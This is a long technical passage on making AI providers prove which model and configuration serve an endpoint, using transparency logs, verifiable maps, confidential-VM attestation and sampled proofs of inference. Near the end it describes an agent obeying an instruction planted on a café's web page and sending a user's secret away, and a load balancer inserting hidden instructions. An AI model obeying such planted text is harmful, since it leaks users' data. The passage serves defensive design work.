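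Galicer and colleagues also planned for a corrupted log. WhatsApp would restore a backup or start again from the last good state, or from nothing if necessary. It would agree with Cloudflare on a new *namespace* (Cloudflare's name for one audited log) and tell the public. Cloudflare can disable the old namespace so that it accepts no more epochs. Finally, WhatsApp would release a new version of its app.

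An AI provider can't copy that last step, because its customers run their own programs, and many of these would keep checking the old log until someone edited a settings file. The provider should publish in advance an address where customers can learn about a replacement log, and a separate recovery key with which it will sign the announcement. Witnesses should sign the announcement too. Otherwise, a provider could hide past entries by falsely claiming that its log was corrupted and starting a new one.

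### Apple puts more of the checking on the device

Apple's iMessage Contact Key Verification was available by mid-December 2023, when The Eclectic Light Company's *How you can now verify iMessage contacts* (2023) covered it. Its directory maps an email address or phone number to the public keys of all the user's devices. The directory is a log-backed map, meaning a changing table accompanied by a Merkle log, and Apple bases its structure on CONIKS.

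Each user also has an account key, which their device generates and stores in iCloud Keychain. Apple can't read the keychain because the user's devices encrypt it. The account key signs the keys of the user's devices, so contacts don't each have to approve a new phone.

Apple usually adds changes to the map within minutes, but people expect a new phone to work at once. The service therefore issues a signed promise to add the change, like the temporary binding in CONIKS. The Messages app accepts the promise immediately and later checks that Apple added the change within 48 hours.

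An attacker who controlled Apple's service could sign a promise for a false key and use that key until the promise's deadline. A false record for `chat` could likewise last longer than a short evaluation, so the invented provider's promises for emergency changes should have a deadline of one epoch.

Users have to turn the feature on. Once Alice has done so, her devices make these checks by themselves:

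- They compare the keys Apple's directory gives for Bob with the map.
- They regularly look up Alice's own entry and compare it with records in an encrypted database that only her devices can change.
- They check that the critical logs have only grown, work that WhatsApp leaves to outside parties.
- They compare log hashes with other people's devices, which arrive inside the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages.

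An attacker between Alice and Bob could replace the hashes in their conversation, but not those in Alice's conversations with everyone else. Customers of an AI provider can't exchange hashes this way, because their messages go to the provider and not to each other.

If Alice and Bob have both turned the feature on and a check on Bob's keys fails, Alice sees an error in their conversation. If a check on her own entry fails, she gets a notification and a mark on the Settings icon. Apple wanted warnings to be "rare and accurate" and didn't want users to have to look for a sign that all is well.

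Bob's entry in the map records whether he has turned the feature on. Otherwise a compromised directory could tell Alice that Bob doesn't use verification, and her phone would have no reason to warn her. If only some of the invented provider's endpoints promise attestation, the record should likewise include that promise. Otherwise the provider could drop attestation for one customer and claim that the endpoint never had it.

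People who want more certainty can compare short codes. When Alice marks Bob's code as verified, her devices save a hash of his account key and warn her if the key changes. A journalist can publish a code on a website so a source can check the key before sending a first message. A customer could similarly store the record hash from an evaluator's report and refuse to use the endpoint if the record changes.

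Apple's log receives more than two billion entries a week, about 3,300 a second. The largest certificate log took roughly four years to collect that many. Apple said this scale was why it launched with an internal auditing service, and that it planned to share more about public auditing in 2024. It acknowledged that some inconsistencies are visible only to third-party auditors. An internal audit can find bugs, but it offers no protection if Apple is dishonest or if an attacker controls both the directory and the audit.

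### Signal requires three signatures

Signal, an encrypted messenger, introduced its key transparency system on 11 August 2026. The system maps phone numbers and usernames to public keys. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes a log combined with prefix trees, based on an earlier draft of the IETF protocol. Yen writes that every change gets its own log entry and new prefix tree. This would be practical for an AI model provider making 200 changes a day, and customers would not have to wait for the next hourly map.

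The Signal app regularly checks the user's own entries. To check a contact, the user must open the page with the contact's safety number (a code that two people can compare by hand) and tap a button. The app makes these lookups without logging in, so Signal can't tie them to an account. This also makes it harder to prepare a false answer for a particular user. The invented provider could likewise allow lookups without a login for its public endpoints.

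Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits (Trail of Bits, 2026). Signal's own signature doesn't protect against a dishonest Signal, but it could maintain a split view only if both outside companies cooperated. Trail of Bits wrote its auditor from scratch, based on the specification, and runs it without payment.

The app accepts a checkpoint if all three auditors have endorsed its history within the last seven days. A dishonest server could therefore take a checkpoint from Monday that has all three signatures and start a separate history for Alice from that point. The auditors would not sign the new entries, but Alice's app would not raise an alarm until the following Monday.

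The seven-day limit lets an auditor go offline for several days without disturbing users, but it would be far too long for AI endpoints. An evaluation could run from Monday to Friday within that time, and the invented provider would make 1,400 changes. If the provider instead required all three signatures every hour, any one auditor could stop customers from verifying anything. Requiring two of the three would be more practical, as long as the provider runs none of the auditors itself.

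If the app can't verify the log or finds an unexpected key, it tells the user that "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device." Trail of Bits notes that the feature can also be unavailable for other reasons, so users can't tell from the message whether they face an attack or an ordinary limitation. For example, Signal can't run the check if two people connected by username and the user doesn't have the other's phone number. According to Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?*, the check may also stop working when a contact changes their number. Signal recommends comparing safety numbers in those cases.

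Cloudflare now audits WhatsApp, Messenger and Signal. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* raises the question of whether auditing is too concentrated in one company and presents Trail of Bits as the answer, because Signal's design still works if Cloudflare fails. According to Galicer and colleagues, there are so few auditors because few people understand what auditing guarantees, every system uses a different design, and large directories take a lot of resources to check. Only the last of these problems disappears for a directory of 5,000 endpoints.

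### Proton borrows the certificate logs

Proton maps each email address to a signed list of key fingerprints. *Proton Key Transparency Whitepaper* (Göbel and Huigens, 2024) gives a normal interval of four hours between epochs and a maximum of 72 hours. Proton uses website certificates as a bulletin board, with a hash of the directory's whole history in each certificate's domain name. Proton's app accepts a root only if the certificate comes from an authority on a built-in list and has promises of inclusion from two certificate logs run by different operators.

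The app also depends on an outsider searching the certificate logs for conflicting roots. Göbel and Huigens warn that such a search can miss entries. The app does not check the second, shorter name in each certificate, so a dishonest server could put anything there, and anyone searching for conflicts has to use the long name.

Proton's server can hand out a new key before the next epoch. The app stores the key and later checks that it has appeared in the tree. But the server does not sign this early answer, so if the key never appears, the user can't prove to anyone else that the server sent it. Apple's signed promises avoid this problem and require only one extra signature.

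Two of Proton's rules for email addresses carry over to AI endpoints. The first is to ignore dots, dashes and underscores in the part before the @ sign, along with a plus sign and anything between it and the @. The rule is fixed and public. If the server could choose a different rule for each customer, it could tell Bob's app to remove all vowels, so that a search for `alice@proton.me` would return the key of `lc@proton.me`. Alice, whose app received the normal rule, would still find her own key. An AI provider's naming rule should likewise be fixed in the customer's software, never sent with the lookup result.

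The second rule concerns addresses without an entry. A domain's owner can direct mail for unknown addresses to one mailbox, so Proton returns two proofs for every lookup, one showing whether the requested address exists and the other whether the domain has such a mailbox. Some providers might similarly send requests for an unknown model name to a default model. A lookup for `vision` could then return a proof that `vision` has no record and a second proof for a reserved label such as `@default`, which no endpoint can use as its name.

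Proton's app checks keys whenever it looks them up, and it regularly checks the user's own entries. It warns the user if it finds a key they did not create. The server may delete a replaced entry after 90 days, and outside auditors check that it deletes nothing earlier.

### The provider supplies the software that checks it

Most of these checks run inside an app supplied by the company being checked. WhatsApp's app contains the public key it uses to verify the directory's signature, and WhatsApp can replace the app and the key in one update. A company that wanted to show Alice a false key could also send her a version of the app that skips the comparison.

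The checks usually run without showing the user a result. Apple's app shows a warning only when something is wrong, so an app that had stopped checking would look the same as one whose checks had all passed. Signal and WhatsApp show the result when the user asks for it, with a green mark if the check passed, but an altered app could show the same mark without checking.

Publishing the source code lets outsiders see which checks the app should make, but users still need to know that the app on their phone came from that code. Cloudflare has offered a partial remedy for WhatsApp's browser version since 2022. A browser extension called Code Verify compares a hash of the code running in the browser with the hash that Cloudflare holds for that version. This would reveal if one user were sent different code, but it can't show that the code sent to everyone is trustworthy.

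Customers of an AI endpoint are in a better position, because they choose the program that sends their requests. They would lose this advantage if the invented provider built the checks only into its own client library. The provider should publish test cases with correct and incorrect proofs so that others can write independent checkers, as Trail of Bits did from a specification. A customer can then use a checker from a university or a competitor, pin its version, and record every check, whether it succeeds or fails. A gap in that record would show that the checks had stopped.

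Galicer and colleagues point out that WhatsApp can ask a user for confirmation, while an automated system has nobody to ask. A customer must therefore decide in advance what its software does after a failed lookup of `chat`. The customer might stop a safety evaluation, since the results would come from an unknown model, but let a shopping assistant continue and flag the incident.

| Choice | Who made it | What it would mean for AI endpoints |
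|---|---|---|
| Epochs of a few minutes or less | WhatsApp, Messenger | Affordable at 200 changes a day, but customers with a strict age limit would soon notice an outage |
| Up to 72 hours between epochs | Proton | As many as 600 changes could happen before customers saw a new root |
| New values valid before they are in the map | Apple with a signed promise, Proton without one | Useful only for emergency changes, with a signature and a short deadline |
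| Contacts checked when the user asks | WhatsApp, Signal | Unsuitable, since a program must check by itself before each job |
| Users' devices check their own entries regularly | Apple, Signal, Proton | Works for `acme-chat`, while `chat` needs an outside monitor |
| One outside auditor | WhatsApp, Messenger | Better than none, but customers depend on one company and its software |
| All auditors must sign, within seven days | Signal | One honest outside auditor is enough, but seven days is too long and requiring every signature makes outages likely |
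| Internal audit at launch | Apple | Finds bugs, but gives customers no protection from the provider |
| Roots in certificate logs | Proton | A cheap extra record, often too slow for hourly lookups |
| Hashes exchanged in encrypted messages | Apple | Customers have no shared channel, so research groups would have to publish the roots they see |
| Checks built into the provider's app | All five | Avoidable, because customers can run a checker that somebody else wrote |

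## Tying the map entry to the model that answers

Key transparency works because the key's owner, who is outside the company, already knows what the key should be. According to the IETF architecture draft, a malicious entry is generally as visible to the owner as to the owner's contacts.

As the comparison with CONIKS showed, the `chat` endpoint has no owner who can check its entry independently. Alice's phone generated her key, so a true copy existed outside the company before the directory had an entry for her. The provider chose and loaded the configuration for `chat` and wrote the record, so only the provider has a true copy.

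A false entry is also easier to hide in a configuration map than in a key directory. Bob's phone encrypts his message with the key it looked up. If that key is false, Alice's phone can't decrypt the message, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to intercept every message and encrypt it again with her real key. A customer of `chat` only reads the entry. Their requests go to the same address and are answered whatever the entry contains, so a false entry requires no extra work from the provider and nobody notices a fault.

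### Who vouches for the value

The 2026 survey of authenticated dictionaries, *SoK*, sorts verifiable maps into five trust models, according to who defines the values and whom the users have to trust. Three of the models fit endpoints:

| Trust model | Who decides which value is correct | Existing example | Endpoint that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outsourced storage | One trusted source signs the data, and untrusted servers host it | Amazon QLDB, a ledger database | `chat`, if customers trust the provider |
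| Audited transparency | No trusted source; auditors check the structure and users check their own entries | WhatsApp, iMessage | `chat`, if customers don't trust the provider |
| Self-sovereign | Each user signs the entries for their own labels | Keybase, a messaging and file-sharing service | `acme-chat`, if Acme signs its records |

In public outsourced storage, a valid proof means that the customer received exactly the value the source defined. This helps if another company hosts the invented provider's lookup service, because that company can't alter the records. It doesn't protect against the provider, since whatever the provider signs counts as correct.

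Customers who want to check the provider need audited transparency, which requires auditors to confirm that the map follows its rules and users to recognise false entries. Auditors can check the map for `chat`, but `chat` has no users who would recognise a false entry.

Acme signs a description that the provider supplied, so its signature on the `acme-chat` records shows what Acme agreed to but not what the servers loaded.

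*SoK* also counts false accusations as a kind of attack. Alice can tell that she didn't make a change to her key, but she can't prove it to anyone else, so a user could invent such a complaint to damage a service's reputation. Similarly, a customer who claims that `chat` answered with configuration B while the record named D can't prove it, and an honest provider can't refute a false claim.

### A public statement that the provider can't take back

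The map does force the provider to give everyone the same answer, and it keeps the provider from denying that answer later. Suppose the provider records D for `chat` while running the cheaper B. Witnesses have signed the checkpoint, so the provider can't later claim that it recorded B all along, or that a single customer received a faulty record. If a former employee or a court-appointed expert then shows from internal files that B was running, the signed record proves that the provider made a false statement, and when. Without the map, the two sides would be arguing about what a documentation page said months earlier.

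Outside tests can raise suspicion sooner. The behavioural fingerprints developed by Leshin, Shah and colleagues detect changes in an endpoint's answers. If the answers shift while the record stays at version 7, either the record is false or something it doesn't cover has changed.

Such tests can't show which part of the record is false. Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem. A model whose scores the operator adjusts can produce exactly the same distribution of answers as a different, unadjusted model. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, however many answers they collect, without further assumptions, privileged access or attestation.

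### Checking the machine against the map

Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes *measurements*, which are hashes of the virtual machine's initial software and settings. On request, the processor signs a report of these measurements using a key that is unique to the chip and certified by the chip's maker.

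The invented provider can use these reports by adding a `measurement` field to each configuration in a record. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software does this:

```
record = lookup("chat")          # checks proofs, checkpoint and its age
conn   = open_connection("chat")
report = conn.attestation_report

require maker_signature_is_valid(report)
require report.connection_key == hash(conn.server_public_key)
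require report.measurement in measurements_listed(record)

conn.send(prompt)
```

The signature check shows that the report comes from a genuine chip. With this check alone, the provider could keep one correctly configured machine and forward its reports from many others. The next line prevents this by tying the report to the connection. The software in the virtual machine generates the connection's private key in protected memory and has the processor include the hash of the public key in the report. Only that virtual machine can complete the connection, so the customer knows that the report describes the machine at the other end. Engineers call this combination *attested TLS*, after the protocol that encrypts web connections.

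Last, the customer checks that the map's `chat` record lists the measurement in the report. The report proves that a machine runs software with that measurement, but it doesn't show whether `chat` is supposed to run that software. If the provider sends a `chat` request to a machine that serves `search`, the report is genuine, but the customer refuses the connection because the `chat` record doesn't list that machine's measurement.

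Attestation also changes two things that customers previously had to take on trust:

- During a rollout, the record lists both C and D, each with its own measurement. The report tells the customer which of the two is answering.
- The provider has to publish a record before it switches a server. If it starts E first, customers whose record lists only D will refuse to connect, so the provider's own mistake stops its traffic.

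The staleness bound remains, so with hourly epochs a machine that still runs a replaced configuration can pass the check for up to 64 minutes. A customer who keeps a connection open for days has to look up the record again every epoch, because the check at the start doesn't cover later changes to the map.

### How the weights get into the measurement

As described earlier, the weights are too large for the software image that the processor measures, so the image holds their hashes and a loader that checks the files at startup. In outline, the loader does this:

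```
for name, expected in digests_in_image:
    data = copy_to_protected_memory(download(name))
    if sha256(data) != expected:
        stop
start_model_server()
```

If the provider swaps the weights but leaves the hashes in the image unchanged, the loader stops. If it changes the hashes too, the image has a measurement that the record doesn't list. The loader should hash the copy in protected memory and load that same copy. If it checked a file on an ordinary disk and read it again later, whoever controls the disk could replace the file in between.

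A measurement is useful to a customer only after someone has examined the software behind it. For each new image, an auditor has to confirm that the hashes inside it match the `weights` field of the record, that the loader stops on a mismatch, and that the software has no other way to fetch a model. The last check matters because the processor measures only what the machine starts with, so a program that later downloads new instructions keeps its old measurement.

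### A system that does most of this

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* presents CORDE, a working system for a different purpose. It runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine and records each piece of user data that leaves the machine, such as a search query, in a log the user can inspect. Like the map, its attestation has to establish whether the machine runs the expected software.

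The report from CORDE's model server covers the virtual machine image, the hashes of the software containers, the commands that start them and the storage they can reach. This software includes a loader like the one above and a program that must confirm that the GPU is in confidential mode and has valid attestation of its own before the model server can start. The user needs to check only one report because the attested software has already checked the GPU.

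Users also need to know which measurements to expect. CORDE's provider publishes them, but the design leaves out of scope how to make that publication trustworthy and suggests a separate transparency log. In an endpoint directory, the map fills that role, and CORDE supplies the evidence from the machine that the map lacks.

CORDE was tested on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark for AI agents. Tasks took an average of 154.34 seconds with the disclosure records and 153.66 without them, an increase of 0.44%. Both versions ran in a confidential virtual machine, so this increase doesn't include the overhead of attestation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 20% overhead for confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which is more relevant to a provider that has none of this in place.

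The developers also injected faults, and their proxies blocked traffic when the log's identity or the configuration differed from what the user expected. All 13,402 tool requests that the outside server received matched a record in the log. The developers report no test with a replaced weight file, so the only support for the loader's check is its design.

Reviewing the code is a larger job than its length suggests. CORDE's checker, which searches for ways that private data could leak, started from six blocks with 184 lines of code. It followed their calls into libraries and inspected 41,622 statements in the compiler's intermediate form in just under eight minutes. It didn't inspect vLLM, the model server, which CORDE treats as trusted. An auditor who wants to know which model answers has to examine vLLM most closely.

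### Prompts and other settings that change often

The invented provider could also put the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings into the image. Every new system prompt would then produce a new image and a new measurement, and auditors might have 200 images to examine on a busy day.

The provider can keep the software image stable by loading settings such as the prompt at startup. The attested software reads the prompt and its salt, computes the commitment, and sends it over the attested connection to the customer, who compares it with the commitment in the record. Auditors then have to review the prompt-loading program only once, and the prompt stays secret.

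CORDE handles some of its own settings this way. The proxies at the edge of each service receive the expected measurements and the log's public key from outside the image, so the hardware report doesn't cover them. The proxies compare hashes of these settings over the attested connection and forward traffic only if they match.

### Apple and WhatsApp publish logs of allowed software

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* runs the Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even Apple, can access the data sent there. The rule meant to enforce this is that devices send data only to servers that can "cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The list is an append-only log of software measurements.

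According to Apple's text, reposted by a user on the forum of the German technology site ComputerBase, researchers can compare each published image with its measurements in the log. Apple publishes the image within 90 days of logging it, or when an update is available if that is sooner, so researchers may first see a release weeks after it began serving users. The invented provider would make 18,000 changes in 90 days, so its auditors need each image before it goes into service.

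SecurityWeek reports that Apple has released source code for CloudAttestation, which validates the servers' reports, and Thimble, which enforces the rule on the user's device. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders list the releases, check the log's consistency, and download and start each release.

Apple's stated rule requires a listed release, but not necessarily the newest one, so it has the same gap as any plain log. If the invented provider copied the scheme, it couldn't run secret software, but it could return to any configuration it had ever logged. Apple may close this gap by other means, such as an expiry date for each release.

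The difference matters less for Apple's purpose, because a phone's owner wants to know that the server will keep their data private, and every listed release is supposed to do that. But an evaluator who tested D needs to know that D is answering, so a proof that the server runs one of several hundred approved configurations is of little use.

The engineering reference sysdesign-wiki reports that Meta names a third-party log of its virtual machine images for Private Processing, the service in which WhatsApp runs AI features. Having a third party keep the log makes it harder for Meta to remove an entry. A listing proves that Meta declared an image but, like Apple's rule, doesn't prove that the image is the newest.

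Two other services use logs in a similar way. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, including its method for matching binaries to a transparency log. Google says that an outside auditor validated the design of the first release and that more transparency and attestation features are planned. Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, records its code measurements with Sigstore, a public log for signed software, and its clients compare them with the hardware's report.

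According to these documents, none of the four services publishes a verifiable map of its live configurations. They prove only that the software is on a list. Some other AI provider may publish such a map.

The provider could also build the map on top of such a log. It would keep logging every approved image, and the map would show which one `chat` should run now. Software that already checks a server's report against a log would need one extra lookup.

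### Text added before the attested machine

The encrypted connection may end at the provider's load balancer, which passes each request on to an attested machine. The balancer can then add a hidden instruction to the request, such as one to favour a partner's products. The machine still runs exactly the recorded software, but its input includes text that the customer didn't write. The balancer could also rewrite the answer on its way back.

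The connection therefore has to end inside the attested machine. The balancer then handles only encrypted data, which it can deliver or drop but not edit. Auditors still have to confirm that the attested software adds nothing beyond the recorded system prompt.

Some routers have to read the request, for example to send easy questions to a cheaper model. The record must include a measurement of any such router, and the router's code has to check every model server behind it before forwarding anything. CORDE's model server and log service verify each other in this way before exchanging data.

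Conversations can also move between machines. CORDE stores them encrypted, and another machine may continue one while the user is offline. Its log service therefore releases the decryption key only to a machine with the expected measurement. Checking only the first machine is also not enough for customers who leave long agent jobs running on `chat`.

Attested software can still do harmful things with outside material. In a demonstration with invented data, a user gave CORDE's agent a secret, told it not to pass the secret on, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The agent followed an instruction on the café's web page to send the secret to another address. The machine was running only the expected programs. The log recorded the leak, so the user could find it afterwards. An endpoint that retrieves documents or calls tools can likewise change its answers while its record in the map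 stays the same.

### When the hardware is at fault

CORDE assumes that the processor protects the virtual machine and that the chip maker certifies only genuine chips. It excludes attacks that extract secrets from timing or other side effects of the processor's work. For an endpoint directory, the greatest danger is a stolen signing key. Anyone who extracted the key from one chip could sign reports with any measurement, including the one the record lists for `chat`, and serve B from ordinary computers.

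This is a bigger concern for AI endpoints than for most uses of attestation, because the company being checked may own the machines and be able to open them.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extra protections for servers that Apple doesn't own. Apple now runs some workloads on Google Cloud, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. It doesn't rely on confidential computing alone against attackers with privileged access to the machine. Two of its measures would help an endpoint directory:

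- For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation has to rest on at least two independent vendors. A key stolen from one vendor's chip is then not enough.
- An append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to the service. A report from any other chip can be genuine and still not count.

The ledger is more convincing at Apple than it would be at the invented provider. Google supplies the machines, and Apple decides which software its devices will trust, so a false entry would probably require both companies to take part. A provider that lists its own machines can add a compromised one. If it rents its servers, the cloud company could sign the list instead.

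Despite its resources, Apple did not have all the protections in place on the first day of the Google Cloud version. It says it will add the rest gradually over a summer preview.

### Proving the computation itself

Attestation identifies the software, but the customer must still infer what it computed. With a proof of inference, the provider shows directly that a particular answer came from a particular model, without revealing the weights.

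Producing such a proof for every answer is too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, takes around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters. IMMACULATE avoids most of that work by proving only a random sample of answers.

The provider first publishes a hash commitment to a full-precision reference model. While serving requests, it records the model's scores each time the software chooses a token, and returns a commitment to those scores with each answer. For the largest open models, the provider needs to store only about a kilobyte per token. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.

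The same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the proof can't require an identical result. Instead, the prover runs the reference model on the same sequence of tokens and measures how far its probabilities are from the recorded ones. For LLaMA3-70B in the usual 16-bit format, the distance exceeded 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at 0.017% of the steps. That share rose to 1.7% when the server used an 8-bit format, and to 11% when it substituted the much smaller LLaMA3-8B.

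Guo and colleagues flag an answer if too many of its steps exceed a threshold. They measured these costs and detection rates, with ranges across three sets of questions:

| Model | Throughput lost to recording | Time to prove one answer, compared with GPU inference | 8-bit answers flagged | Answers from a smaller model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.3% | 400 times | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
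| Qwen3-32B | 0.3% | 400 times | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.9% | 900 times | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.0% | 800 times | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested |

A single audit seldom catches the 8-bit format, so the method needs many. Guo and colleagues assume 3,000 audits a day and tolerate up to three flagged answers, which gives an honest provider less than a one in ten million chance of failing on a given day. A few thousand test requests produced no false alarms, so they estimated the false alarm rate by fitting a statistical model to the rare extreme results.

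If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, the audits have at least a 30% chance of detecting it each day. The chance of detection rises to about 83% over a five-day safety evaluation, and the chance of the provider going undetected for a month is about 1 in 40,000.

The invented provider would have to run these audits for each endpoint it wants to cover, or 15 million a day for all 5,000 labels. Guo and colleagues call the overhead negligible because they assume that auditors test fewer than one request in 100,000. At 3,000 audits a day, an endpoint would need more than 300 million daily requests to meet that assumption. If it received a million, 0.3% would be audited, and at 400 times the normal serving time, the proofs would take longer than serving all the requests. Public endpoints with heavy traffic could support the method, but `acme-chat` almost certainly couldn't.

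Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats on at least a tenth of all requests to save money. If a provider gave a different model only to Acme, or only for an afternoon, random audits from other accounts would probably miss it. The paper's experiments cover smaller models and lower precision, but not hidden prompts or filters.

The abstract of *IMMACULATE* describes detection without trusted hardware, but the prototype computes its proofs in a virtual machine protected by Intel's confidential computing technology. The times in the table are for that version. A purely mathematical proof would take much more computation, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The prototype does show that the GPUs serving ordinary requests need no confidential mode, which helps providers whose chips lack one.

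The map is a natural place to publish the commitment that IMMACULATE needs. If the provider sent the commitment privately, it could give auditors one reference model and customers another. In the `chat` record, everyone sees the same commitment, and a new version number marks every change. The commitment needs its own field because the existing `weights` digest covers the files as the servers hold them, after any quantization.

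Anchuri and colleagues reduce the computation in another way. The server commits to all the internal values it computed for an answer, using a Merkle tree. The client picks a random value in the output and checks that it follows from the model's weights and the values one layer earlier. It then picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. The server only has to open a few entries of the tree, which takes milliseconds.

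In tests by Anchuri and colleagues on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, this check always exposed a model that behaved very differently. It isn't guaranteed to detect a similar model, such as a lightly modified copy, and the opened entries reveal some of the weights. That disclosure doesn't matter for openly published models, so their provider could adopt the check by putting the Merkle root of the weights in the endpoint's record. If the weights of `chat` are secret, the provider would have to wait for a version that hides them, which Anchuri and colleagues discuss but have not built.

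## Choosing and sizing a design: a worked example

A machine's attestation report is the same size whatever kind of directory a customer checks it against. The provider can therefore choose a directory by what it costs and by who has to do the checking. It has three main candidates:

- a plain log, which every customer replays in full to find the newest entry for `chat`
- a log-derived map, computed from the same log
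- a versioned directory such as SEEMless or the IETF protocol, where each version of a label has its own entry

A second, larger invented provider shows what changes with size. It sells customised assistants and gives each customer an endpoint with their own system prompt, for a total of 10 million labels and 500,000 changes a day.

### Sizes for 5,000 labels and for 10 million

The figures assume 1 kB log entries and 32-byte hashes. A proof in a tree of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes.

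| | 5,000 labels, 200 changes a day | 10 million labels, 500,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries after a year | 73,000 | 182.5 million |
| Inclusion proof in the log | 17 hashes, 544 bytes | 28 hashes, 896 bytes |
| Proof in the map | 13 hashes, 416 bytes | 24 hashes, 768 bytes |
| New entries to replay each day | 200 kB | 500 MB |
| Entries to replay after a year | 73 MB | 182.5 GB |
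| Hashes to audit a day's map changes | 83 kB | 384 MB |

The larger provider has 2,000 times as many labels, but its map proof is less than twice as long. The work needed for replay grows in proportion to the number of changes.

The last row counts a separate proof for each change (200 changes × 13 hashes × 32 bytes = 83,200 bytes). Changes in an hourly map share the hashes near the root, which reduces the daily totals to about 55 kB and 130 MB, plus the changed leaves.

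An auditor who checked only these hashes would save about 145 kB a day but couldn't tell whether the invented provider's new records follow the mapping rule.

The three designs compare as follows, with lookup sizes that exclude the record and the witnesses' signatures:

| | Plain log | Log-derived map | Versioned directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lookup after a year, 5,000 labels | 73 MB | 1.1 kB | 2 to 5 kB |
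| First lookup after a year, 10 million labels | 182.5 GB | 1.5 kB | 3 to 15 kB |
| An outside checker's daily download, 5,000 labels | 200 kB | 200 kB | about 100 kB |
| An outside checker's daily download, 10 million labels | 500 MB | 500 MB | about 450 MB |

In the last column, the lower lookup sizes are for SEEMless and the higher ones are for the IETF draft. All the sizes are based on seven versions of `chat` at the invented provider and 18 versions of an average label at the larger one.

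### Who can still replay the log

At 100 megabits a second, a program downloads the invented provider's 73 MB in about six seconds. That delay could be acceptable for a single program, but a company that starts 1,000 jobs a day would download 73 GB daily. It would do better to run one service that keeps a copy of the log and fetches 200 kB of new entries a day. Valsorda thinks full downloads are probably fine for the small keyserver and even for Go's checksum database, but a scaling problem for website certificates.

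At the larger provider, the first download takes about four hours at the same speed. An average label changes 18 times a year, so a customer would read 10 million entries for each one that concerned them. No ordinary customer would do this, but an auditor could, because once it has caught up, it downloads 500 MB a day, or a steady 46 kilobits a second. Updating the map for one hour's 21,000 changes takes about half a million hashes, or roughly a second of computing. An auditor who starts late has more to do, because after five and a half years the log would hold a billion entries and a terabyte of data, the scale for which Hutchinson proposes verifiable indexes.

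Replay also uses the provider's bandwidth. If 10,000 customers each fetched 500 MB a day, they would download 5 TB a day in total. Current log software reduces the load by publishing the tree's hashes in fixed blocks called tiles, as Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* explains. A finished tile never changes, so any cache can hold a copy. Clients work out which tiles they need and build the proofs themselves, but they have to download whole tiles. With 256 hashes per tile, a client needs several kilobytes of tiles to assemble a 544-byte proof. The provider can avoid this for map lookups by sending finished proofs.

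### When hidden labels start to matter

Most of the larger provider's labels are customers' names, so the provider has to hide them. If each entry holds only a VRF output, a version number and a commitment, its size falls from 1 kB to about 100 bytes, and the daily replay falls from 500 MB to about 50 MB. Auditors can still rebuild the map and check that versions follow one another.

They can also see which entries belong to the same hidden label. The survey of authenticated dictionaries, *SoK*, distinguishes hiding an entry's content from hiding when and how often someone updates it. A VRF on the label alone hides only the content.

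Suppose Acme announces each improvement to its assistant on the day it goes live, and changes are spread evenly over labels and days. About 5% of the larger provider's labels change on any given day. An outsider who knows one of Acme's dates can narrow its label down to 500,000 candidates. Two dates leave 25,000, and five leave only about three labels besides Acme's. At the invented provider, where 4% of labels change each day, three dates are usually enough to identify the label. A customer is therefore somewhat harder to identify in a larger directory. A provider with a single confidential endpoint already has this problem.

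A versioned directory solves this problem by breaking the link between a label's versions, so the label's owner must check that the versions are consecutive. At the larger provider, an owner using SEEMless could check a year of history for a label with 18 versions using roughly 90 kB of data.

The larger provider's customers are also better able to do this than the users of `chat`. They wrote their own system prompts, so if the provider gave them the salt, they would recognise a record with a different prompt. They still couldn't tell whether the weights in the record were the ones running.

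### What a cleverer structure could save

*SoK* compares more than 30 schemes and finds that they fall into two groups by server running time. In the first, lookups and updates both take time proportional to log n. In the second, one operation takes constant time and the other takes time proportional to n. No known scheme does better on both operations.

A theoretical result partly explains this. *SoK* cites a 2024 result by Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa about memory checkers, which let a client verify data stored on an untrusted server. If either reads or writes touch only a constant number of memory locations, the other must touch a number that grows as a power of n. An authenticated dictionary can serve as a memory checker, so the limit applies to dictionaries too. It leaves some room for improvement, and *SoK* lists as an open problem whether lookups can be faster than log n while updates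 stay at log n.

The difference hardly matters for the invented provider, because its 200 changes a day would take only a million steps even if each took 5,000. At the larger provider, the same approach would take 5 trillion steps a day, compared with 12 million in a hash tree. The plain log, by contrast, has fast additions but slow lookups.

*SoK* also finds that stronger trust assumptions don't remove this barrier. Several designs without a trusted party are as efficient as those that have one, so an AI provider can't justify asking customers to take its word for each record by claiming that lookups would otherwise be too slow. The three kinds of structure that *SoK* describes are similarly efficient for lookups and updates, and differ mainly in how efficiently someone can check a label's history. A builder choosing between them should start by comparing their history checks.

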